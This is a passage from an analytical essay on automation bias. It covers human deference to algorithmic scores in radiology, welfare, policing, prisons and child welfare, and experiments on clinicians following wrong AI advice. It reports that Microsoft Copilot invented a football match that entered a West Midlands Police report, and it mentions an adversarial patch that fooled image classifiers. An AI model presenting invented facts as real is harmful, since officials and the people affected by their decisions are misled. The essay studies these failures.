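Radiologists who are free to reject the AI's output offer a better test of ordinary decoupling. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, who also observed radiology managers evaluating AI tools, studied doctors using them in three departments of a major American hospital. Their ethnography, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), found that in all three departments the AI often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain than before. Radiologists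 diagnosing lung cancer examined these disagreements, related the AI's result to their own knowledge and regularly used it in their final judgement. Those diagnosing breast cancer or assessing bone age either regularly ignored the result or accepted it without much reflection.

Ignoring the AI fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, but accepting its output without reflection does not, because the tool then shapes the diagnosis. A hospital that reported only how many departments had the software would count all of these responses as adoption. The lung radiologists' approach also took considerable effort from people who were already overextended. The study covered one department for each task, so it cannot separate the effect of that effort from differences between the images, tools and teams.

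Winter and Carusi, in *If You're Going to Trust the Machine*, found that validation and trust developed together, whereas in the chain from score to record, analysts finish validating a model before anyone else starts to trust it. In 2019 they interviewed seven people developing three early-stage tools for diagnosing pulmonary hypertension, a rare and life-shortening lung disease, for a specialist centre at a British teaching hospital. A radiologist on the project re-examined old scans because it was unclear how earlier doctors had reached their diagnoses. A data scientist said it was "priceless" for clinicians to see when the developers were worried and when a problem had gone away.

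Unlike the benefits officer, these clinicians had helped choose the labels and knew what the tests covered, which gave them grounds for confidence in the tool. They trusted colleagues whose work they had seen, so Weber's impersonal authority does not describe them well. It better describes doctors who use the tool but took no part in developing it. Winter and Carusi warn that such doctors may trust it blindly.

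The project also shows how support for a tool can exceed the evidence for it. One clinician championed the screening tool and invited its developers to meet about eight specialists from centres across the UK. The specialists offered plenty of criticism, agreed to collaborate on gathering more evidence and signed a letter, which the developers gave to NHS Digital, the body that then managed health data in England. Someone who saw only the letter might take it as an endorsement of a working tool, although the developers had not yet tested the tool prospectively.

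The interviews suggest that a clinician's confidence in a tool can rest on good reasons that the published score doesn't include, and that colleagues who later rely on the score don't learn those reasons. They cannot establish whether the tools deserved trust, because there were only seven interviewees and they wanted their own projects to succeed.

### When is deference warranted?

The officer might still be right to follow the model, even though she knows nothing about its test. Lange discusses this possibility using the idea of "artificial epistemic authorities", the title of a 2025 paper by Rico Hauswald. These are AI systems in a substantially better position than their user to reach the truth about some subject. The status depends on the user, so a model could be an authority for a new officer but not for an experienced fraud investigator.

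Preemptionism is the view that an authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended it for human authorities. The main argument for it is that the authority has a better track record, and the shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found in human-AI combinations gives this argument some empirical support.

Lange replies that an authority can overlook something that a less expert person knows. A model's success may make such oversights harder to notice, because users assume that its output already reflects their reasons. He also objects that a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained output ends up with no reasons at all. In his alternative, which he calls a total evidence view, the user's other evidence still counts.

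Suppose the model's flags are right 90 per cent of the time, so the odds are nine to one that a flagged claim is fraudulent. The officer then reads the employer's letter. Suppose genuine letters of this kind turn up 20 times as often in honest claims as in fraudulent ones. Dividing the odds by 20 gives 0.45 to one, so the chance of fraud falls to about 31 per cent. She should now doubt the flag, even if the model has a much better record than she does.

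The calculation assumes that the letter is as informative for flagged claims as for others, and that the model had not already processed it. If the model had, dividing by 20 would count the same evidence twice, and the preemptionist's advice would be sound. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the user knows what information the model had.

Lange argues that a user should withhold or revisit deference when the question falls outside the domain in which the model was validated, when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Otherwise, the user should defer. This brings his "total evidence" position closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, and a preemptionist who allowed exceptions could accept most of it.

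The rule also has a gap that matters for automation bias. It refers to reasons the user holds. An officer who leaves the letter unopened has none, so the rule, taken literally, permits her to defer. Lange clearly expects experts to stay active enough to notice exceptions, but his four conditions do not specify how hard they should search for them.

He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect exceptions. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest. Judging by the device counts, a hospital would often struggle to find published evidence that a particular tool meets even the first requirement.

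*Critical Engagement* (2025) adds that models should be designed so that medical practitioners can understand how a recommendation was reached, decide whether to change their own judgement, and improve their practice. The lung radiologists managed some of this with tools that gave no reasons, by going back to what they knew and working through the disagreement. Transparency would presumably have made this easier, but their colleagues' behaviour in the other departments suggests that people also need the time and inclination to use it.

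Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that good performance is enough. She starts from a common distinction between reliance, which can be disappointed, and trust, which only a person can betray. A climber, for example, relies on a rope. Scientists often use instruments they do not understand, and many philosophers consider this acceptable because someone else understands the instrument and can answer for it.

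This arrangement fails for some AI, because its computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including its developers. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how such AI works. She describes how researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would spot that mistake, but might miss a subtler one with the same cause.

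Juan Durán and Nico Formanek take the opposite view, arguing that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque process if they have verified and validated it, tested its robustness and seen it succeed in earlier uses. Koskinen accepts that their account describes scientific practice well, but objects that it justifies only reliance on the machine, whereas scientific collaboration also depends on people who can answer for their contributions.

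Human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen argues that scientists do not accept what went on in a colleague's head as a justification. They expect a public argument that others can examine. She allows that ordinary decision-making is sometimes less demanding, so her argument applies less directly to a manager's choice between two job candidates. It applies more directly to a benefits refusal, because the agency owes the claimant reasons that the claimant can contest.

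The agency can meet part of this demand. Its analysts cannot vouch for every step inside the model, but they can take responsibility for which claims they tested, how they labelled them and how many errors they found. The director can take responsibility for having read their report. If the analysts and the director did these things, the officer has people to trust. If the director saw only the slide and the officer saw only the approval, neither could answer a claimant who asked whether anyone had tested the model on cases like hers.

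## What happens when public agencies rely on model outputs?

The benefits officer is invented, but real caseworkers, police officers and prison staff also see a computer's score when they decide cases. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow such advice more readily because a computer produced it.

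### Advice from a computer or from an expert

In an initial experiment, 605 participants made a staffing decision about school teachers. They saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had. The first group did not stick to the prediction more often than the second, although they would be expected to if people trust computers too much.

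Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with 904 people and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The researchers use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to adopt advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

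An agency could easily miss selective adherence in its records. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 claimants with Dutch surnames and 100 with foreign ones. In one office, officers correct 80 of the mistakes about people with Dutch surnames and 40 of the others. In a second office, officers correct 60 in each group. Both offices have the same override rate, with 120 corrections each, but the first wrongly refuses 60 people with foreign surnames and 20 with Dutch ones.

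The last experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, but the researchers found no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased software.

This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it, because the participants' occupation and the timing changed together. Civil servants might have resisted the stereotype before the scandal too, because of their training or their sense of how an official should answer a survey. Separating these explanations would have required testing civil servants before the scandal or members of the public after it. There may also have been little change, since an effect can be statistically significant in one sample and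 not in another without the two samples differing significantly from each other. If the researchers are right, selective adherence should return as memories of the scandal fade, and repeating the experiment could test that.

The finding on automation bias is also limited, because a comparison between the algorithm and the expert would find no bias in someone who followed both equally often against good evidence. The participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas Skitka's students made their mistakes when they were busy and had to look for it. The Dutch results are therefore good evidence that officials do not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but weak evidence about whether a busy official would look for evidence that contradicts the algorithm.

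### Three systems that staff rarely overrule

Agencies' own records show how staff use model outputs in real decisions under real workloads. The most quoted figure comes from VioGén, a system Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. It calculates a risk level from information about the case, and the police choose protection measures to match. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that women with the lowest scores get an occasional discreet check, while those with the highest may get an alarm button. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

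Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a Spanish foundation, gives the same percentage and concludes that the decision was being left to an algorithm. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that Eticas had limited data. Officials also gave a figure of about 95 per cent in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The three figures may be separate measurements or repetitions of a single one.

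Even if the figure is exact, an override rate does not show whether officers failed to check the scores or had good reason to accept them. AlgorithmWatch's description also suggests that VioGén lets officers raise a score but not lower it. If so, an officer who thinks a score is too high cannot record her disagreement, and the case is counted as agreement.

The Star reports that at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Whether this means the formula ranks women badly depends on how many of all assessed women get such scores. If 85 per cent do, they would account for 56 per cent of the deaths, but each would face less than a quarter of the risk faced by a woman with a higher score. A formula can rank women sensibly even when most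 of the deaths are among those it ranked low, because there are so many of them. Women with high scores also receive protection that presumably prevents some killings, which distorts the comparison.

Spain's interior ministry also reports that 14 per cent of women at low risk and 8 per cent at negligible risk were harmed again. "Low" may be a poor name for a risk of one in seven, since it may discourage an officer from looking further. To find out whether officers relied too much on the score, a reviewer would have to go through the 55 files and ask what each officer could have known that the formula left out. The Markup reports that published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, but that critics object because the evaluators work on the tool with the government.

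Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, an inmate's risk of reoffending. Staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings, and a statistical formula returns a risk level. About 100 senior staff, called validators, then decide whether the level fits the information. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated in an interview that validators agreed with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more" (AlgorithmWatch, *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

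An official report from 2014 found that RisCanvi had rated 77 per cent of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 per cent of those who did not reoffend as low risk. About 82 per cent of the medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend. These figures imply that, roughly, 109 in every 1,000 inmates reoffended, and that RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 84 of them and to 383 of the other 891. If validators change no more than 50 ratings in 1,000, at least 333 of those 383 people would keep their medium or high rating.

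Validators therefore cannot be removing most of the false alarms. That doesn't make them careless, because nobody can know in advance which inmates will reoffend, and it may be reasonable to call an 18 per cent chance a medium risk. The accuracy figures also describe an older version of the tool. But a prison service could not answer concerns about false alarms by pointing to its validators.

Missed cases are even harder for a validator to spot. *Auditoria algorisme RisCanvi resum executiu*, the summary of a 2024 audit, reports that the tool did not give a high-risk rating to between 40 and 100 per cent of the inmates who went on to do what it was meant to predict. These outcomes were rare, at around 5 per cent. The auditors concluded that no choice of thresholds would give good results on every measure, and recommended that experts review how the prisons use the tool.

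Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. An experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi gives some reason to doubt this. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then let them revise their answers after seeing the algorithm's. Participants moved towards the algorithm's predictions and became slightly more accurate. Some participants were professionals who use RisCanvi at work. In focus groups, some of these professionals said they valued such a tool for double-checking difficult cases but would not want full automation. The experiment shows that following the algorithm can improve predictions, but because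 the predictions had no consequences for any prisoner, it does not show that validators follow the algorithm for good reasons.

Staff can also influence a score before it is calculated. A prison psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous may answer a borderline question in the way that raises the risk score, and the score will then match her judgment more closely. Override records would not show this influence.

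Poland's job centres offer the clearest case of staff following a system they did not believe in. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that between 2014 and 2019 every public employment office had to sort unemployed people into profiles by computer. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored answers to 24 questions. It took eight of the answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest. The resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. According to the HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, profile I covered 2 per cent of unemployed people, profile II 65 per cent and profile III 33 per cent. People in profile III had the least chance of receiving assistance.

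Counsellors could change a profile, but the software recorded the change and required them to type in a justification. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they made changes in fewer than one case in 100. It attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

Trust in the profiling system cannot have been very widespread among job centre staff. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent said it should change, although these are the views of offices rather than individual counsellors. Someone who thinks a profile is meaningless has little reason to spend ten minutes defending a different one. Poland's audit office later found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory,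 and the government scrapped it.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A fault in the child-welfare system of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a field experiment. When people call the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, call workers decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models used official records to estimate the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and the chance of another call about the child. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

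The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of real values. A family with a long history could therefore appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Most errors were small, but some moved a case across the mandatory threshold.

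The workers took the tool into account when choosing which cases to investigate. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it arrived, but among cases whose recalculated scores were in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers did not follow the score blindly either. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest, although both sets looked alike on the screen. Among the cases investigated, social workers decided that the family needed services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Workers were just as likely to investigate a case that should have been mandatory even when its placement score appeared more than 12 points too low.

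There is weaker evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake, so they resisted wrong labels somewhat more often but still followed most of them. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. This may have been deliberate, since a needless visit does less harm than leaving a child in danger.

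De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the correct one, but it was also a model's estimate, and workers had legitimate reasons to depart from it. For example, an investigator may have visited the same family the month before. The mandatory label therefore does not identify the right decision, and the 34 per cent of labelled cases that workers left uninvestigated cannot all be counted as mistakes or all as corrections. The study is also retrospective, so it cannot establish what caused the workers' decisions.

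The researchers offer some likely reasons. Workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They probably did not need to notice the software's error, because someone who reads the file and thinks a child is in danger will send an investigator whether the screen shows 12 or 19. New staff who have only worked with the score might behave differently.

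The workers saw no explanation of the score, and it is unclear whether one would have helped. A list of the model's inputs might have shown them the zeros, but they might also have treated the list as a summary of the records and stopped opening the records themselves.

Allegheny and Poland both made it harder for staff to disagree with the software. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval, which sounds more daunting than the written note Poland required. Yet Allegheny workers declined to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory, while Polish counsellors almost never changed a profile. The difference may be due to the information staff had. Allegheny's call workers had an account of a particular child, whereas Polish counsellors had the answers to 24 questions, which the software had already counted. The agencies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

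### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, so there was no model, at least in the modern sense, for anyone to defer to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, used internal documents and public hearings to reconstruct the scheme's history in its 2023 report.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually has only the total an employer paid over a year or another long period. For many years, officials at the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures, picked out discrepancies and investigated them, and could ask employers for payslips. In 2015, the department began replacing this work with income averaging, which spreads the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and treats the average as the person's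 actual earnings in each one.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She was entitled to $500 for each fortnight without work, or $6,500 in all. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, so averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. At that income, her benefit would have been $50. The calculation therefore produces a debt of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

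Averaging annual income into fortnightly amounts is harmless for people with a steady wage but fails for those with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. The old procedure reasonably used a discrepancy between annual and fortnightly figures as a prompt to check a file, but the new scheme treated the discrepancy itself as the finding.

The department could do this because it had shifted the checking to recipients. The law required the department to establish that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to prove that it did not. The department asked them by letter to confirm or correct their income online. Those who disputed the figure had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier and from employers that had closed. If someone did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system used the average.

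In most of these cases, no official had to accept the output as correct. The debt notice made the calculated debt official, and debt collectors then treated it as money owed. Robodebt's designers had removed the check that a person with automation bias stops making. Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the department was raising debts that people did not owe, but the scheme continued.

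In late 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, an internal legal adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, concluded that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later said that no change in the law was necessary and did not explain that the scheme would depend on averaging. Ministers therefore approved something different from what the adviser had examined, and their approval gave everyone below them a reason to assume that the legal question had been settled.

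Outside checks failed in a similar way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The government could then cite the investigation in the scheme's defence. Tribunal members ruled against individual debts based on averaging, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The government did not appeal them, so the question did not reach a court whose ruling would have bound it. A recipient who won had her own debt corrected, but the government kept sending the same notices to other people. In 2018, a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department did not have the advice finalised.

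The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then, according to the judge who approved the settlement of a later class action, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Any accountant could have followed the formula it used, and specialists had identified the error at the start, whereas opaque models make some errors harder to detect. The scheme continued because, under its procedures, nobody who could stop it had to answer for whether the debts were real.

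### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and could later demand the money back. From 2013, it used a machine-learning risk classification model to score applications each month. Developers had trained the model on applications that officials had earlier treated as correct or incorrect. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores.

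The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. A parent's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which many foreign nationals have, so the tax authority did not need this information to judge the risk. The regulator found the use of nationality as an indicator unlawful and discriminatory.

The staff who carried out the manual checks could not have spotted the discrimination from the files in front of them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that they received no information about why an application had a high score. They knew only that the system had rated the parent as high risk. They could ask for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and they were looking for a problem because the selection implied that there was one. Amnesty did not consider the human review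 a real safeguard. That seems right for the discrimination, because a reviewer who sees only the selected files cannot tell who has been left out.

The model's scores ruined parents only in combination with the rules that applied once a check had begun, because a high score was not itself a finding of fraud. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. Officials often classed such parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them a normal repayment plan.

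*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of the parliamentary committee that held hearings on the scandal, blamed politicians, officials and judges. Ministers and parliament had wanted tough action against fraud after earlier abuses. The tax authority had applied the law harshly to whole groups of parents. For years, until October 2019, the highest administrative court had accepted that the law required full repayment. Officials took each court ruling as confirmation that they were acting correctly, and judges presumably took the officials' consistent practice as a sign that the rule was settled.

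Here too, managers did not act on an internal lawyer's warning. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents who had used one childcare agency, and that it should compensate them. Human investigators had targeted the group because they suspected the agency, not because the risk model had picked out each family, so the scandal cannot be attributed entirely to an algorithm. Tens of thousands of parents suffered in all, and no one can calculate from the published inquiries how many would have escaped harm without the model.

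Robodebt largely removed caseworkers from the calculation. In the Dutch scandal, caseworkers still examined families, but they weren't told why those families had been selected, and the law gave them little room to respond proportionately to small mistakes. Both governments put the burden of proof on people who often lacked the necessary papers or couldn't afford a lawyer. Complaints should have led officials to correct the errors, but officials already regarded the people complaining as debtors or suspected fraudsters.

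### The match that never took place

Risk scores usually come from a system that an agency has chosen and approved, but a chatbot's answer can enter an official document without the agency having chosen or approved the chatbot. Before Aston Villa's November 2025 match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, West Midlands Police sent a report to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which was considering whether to exclude the visiting supporters. According to V2 Radio's *Police chief apologises for 'erroneous' Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*, the report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never happened.

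When members of parliament asked how the mistake had occurred, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told them that the force did not use AI, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He and his assistant chief constable blamed a Google search. In January 2026, he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, reproduced in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that officers had used while gathering evidence about the club's previous European fixtures, and had gone into the report without further checks.

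An officer could have caught the error in a minute or two by looking up West Ham's past results, which are public. Nothing about the technology prevented this, whereas the Dutch reviewer could not have found the nationality indicator however carefully she read.

Once the match was in the report, it had the standing of police intelligence. As far as the advisory group knew, it was reading an assessment from the force responsible for public safety, so it had little reason to look up a football result. The origin of the claim was so obscure by then that the chief constable gave parliament the wrong account of it. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* says that he had repeatedly denied the use of AI. His letter apologised and described what he had understood and what others had advised him, which suggests that the force had no reliable record of how its staff had produced the passage.

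According to Computing, Copilot only partly informed the decision to ban the fans, and critics accused the force of misrepresenting the threat more generally. In January 2026, the chief inspector of constabulary sent the Home Secretary his preliminary views. Police Professional reported the central finding in its headline, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. The letter was not the inspectorate's final report, and the chief inspector warned that his views might change as more information arrived.

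If that finding is right, the officers accepted the invented match at least partly because it supported the recommendation they were preparing, and not simply because a computer had produced it. If the output had shown no trouble at the club's previous matches, someone might have searched again. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiment, with a view about football supporters in place of an ethnic stereotype. A chatbot makes the problem worse because it can supply a convenient detail that no human source has reported. Requiring a source for every factual claim, including those the officers agree with, would probably help more than warning them that AI makes mistakes.

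Nobody knows how often public agencies rely on model outputs. For *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. They found that 22 per cent were actively using a generative AI system and 45 per cent knew of its use in their area of work. The survey predates most of the tools now in offices.

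The British government has since given Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in a three-month trial. Participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, which reflects how useful they found it, not whether the work was correct. In a separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, 22 per cent of respondents said they had noticed invented content in Copilot's output, and 43 per cent said they had not. Some of the 43 per cent may have received only accurate answers, while others may have missed invented content, as the officers in Birmingham did, and a survey of users cannot distinguish between the two groups.

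## How do clinicians respond when medical AI is wrong?

Researchers can count the AI mistakes that people fail to notice by running an experiment, which they can't do with a survey of civil servants. In medicine, they choose scans whose correct reading they already know, attach wrong advice to some, and count how many doctors follow it.

### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North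 America, the screen also displayed a heatmap, as a real product might.

The first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of images that readers categorized correctly.

| Readers | Number | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
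| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. If the accuracy figures for correct advice apply to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, the inexperienced readers categorised about 62 per cent of those 40 images correctly and the very experienced about 71 per cent. The simulated AI was right on 70 per cent, so only the most experienced group did better than they would have by copying it, by about one percentage point.

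The first ten images acted as a validation exercise. A system that is wrong on 30 per cent of images would get ten in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time, so a reader who noticed the run of correct answers had fair statistical grounds to think this system was more accurate than that. The researchers then raised the error rate without telling her. A hospital does something similar to its staff when it tries out a model on a small, tidy sample and then switches it on for everybody. The experiment does not show how much the ten images contributed, because no group of readers started with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

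The study also had no unaided readings. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is the difference between their scores with right and wrong advice, so it combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have scored 65 per cent alone, wrong advice lowered their score by 45 points. The scoring also counted a reading as wrong when it was off by a single category, which would not always change what happened to the patient.

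In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not accept it as an estimate of how large the effect is in routine screening. Systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers given in the experiment.

### False alarms and missing marks

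In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI raised false alarms, such as flagging a harmless variation in how an artery branches. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without AI.

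This result looks better for experts than the mammography result, but 30 readings per group probably means three readers, and three other experts might have behaved differently. The tasks also differ. A false alarm on a brain scan marks a particular spot, which an expert can inspect and recognise as an ordinary branch. A BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image, so an expert has less to inspect and reject.

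When the AI misses something, it does not mark a spot for the clinician to check. Taib and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that for the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers fixated on these cases less often and for less time.

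This is the same type of omission error as in Skitka's flight experiment. In the life-support study, most of the students who missed the aid's mistake had opened every reading they needed. The eye movements suggest that the radiologists, by contrast, missed cancers at least partly because they looked less. The 32-point drop is a rough figure because the study had ten readers and a test set deliberately enriched with AI errors.

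### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Radiologists who follow a simulated AI product might have been more careful if they had been taught how AI fails. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had received such training. The figures here come from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

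The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional references. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

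Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Only half the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the effect in those cases was probably about twice as large, or some 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so some physicians never saw the errors.

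The trial cannot show that the training failed. Sánchez points out that it had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so a physician who scored 73 per cent with partly flawed advice may have done worse than she would have alone, or may only have missed the help that the other group got.

Other research suggests that wrong advice does leave doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. It also states that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this probably refers to the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or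 less.

Wrong advice may mislead doctors about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise found no difference between the two sources among Dutch civil servants. A confident but mistaken colleague might therefore cause much the same errors as a mistaken AI, but would affect fewer patients.

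### How an estimate shifts

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows that doctors can reverse a judgment by compromising between their own view and the AI's output, although the reversals in these experiments look like doctors abandoning their view for the AI's.

In one study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a real AI model that was trained on one collection of images and applied to others as well, so its mistakes were realistic. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

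The percentage of tumour cells matters because some genetic tests need a minimum, which the researchers set at 25 per cent. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that minimum, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent and the expert then switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, the 7 per cent mentioned earlier. In another 29, experts switched from the wrong side to the correct side after seeing the AI's advice.

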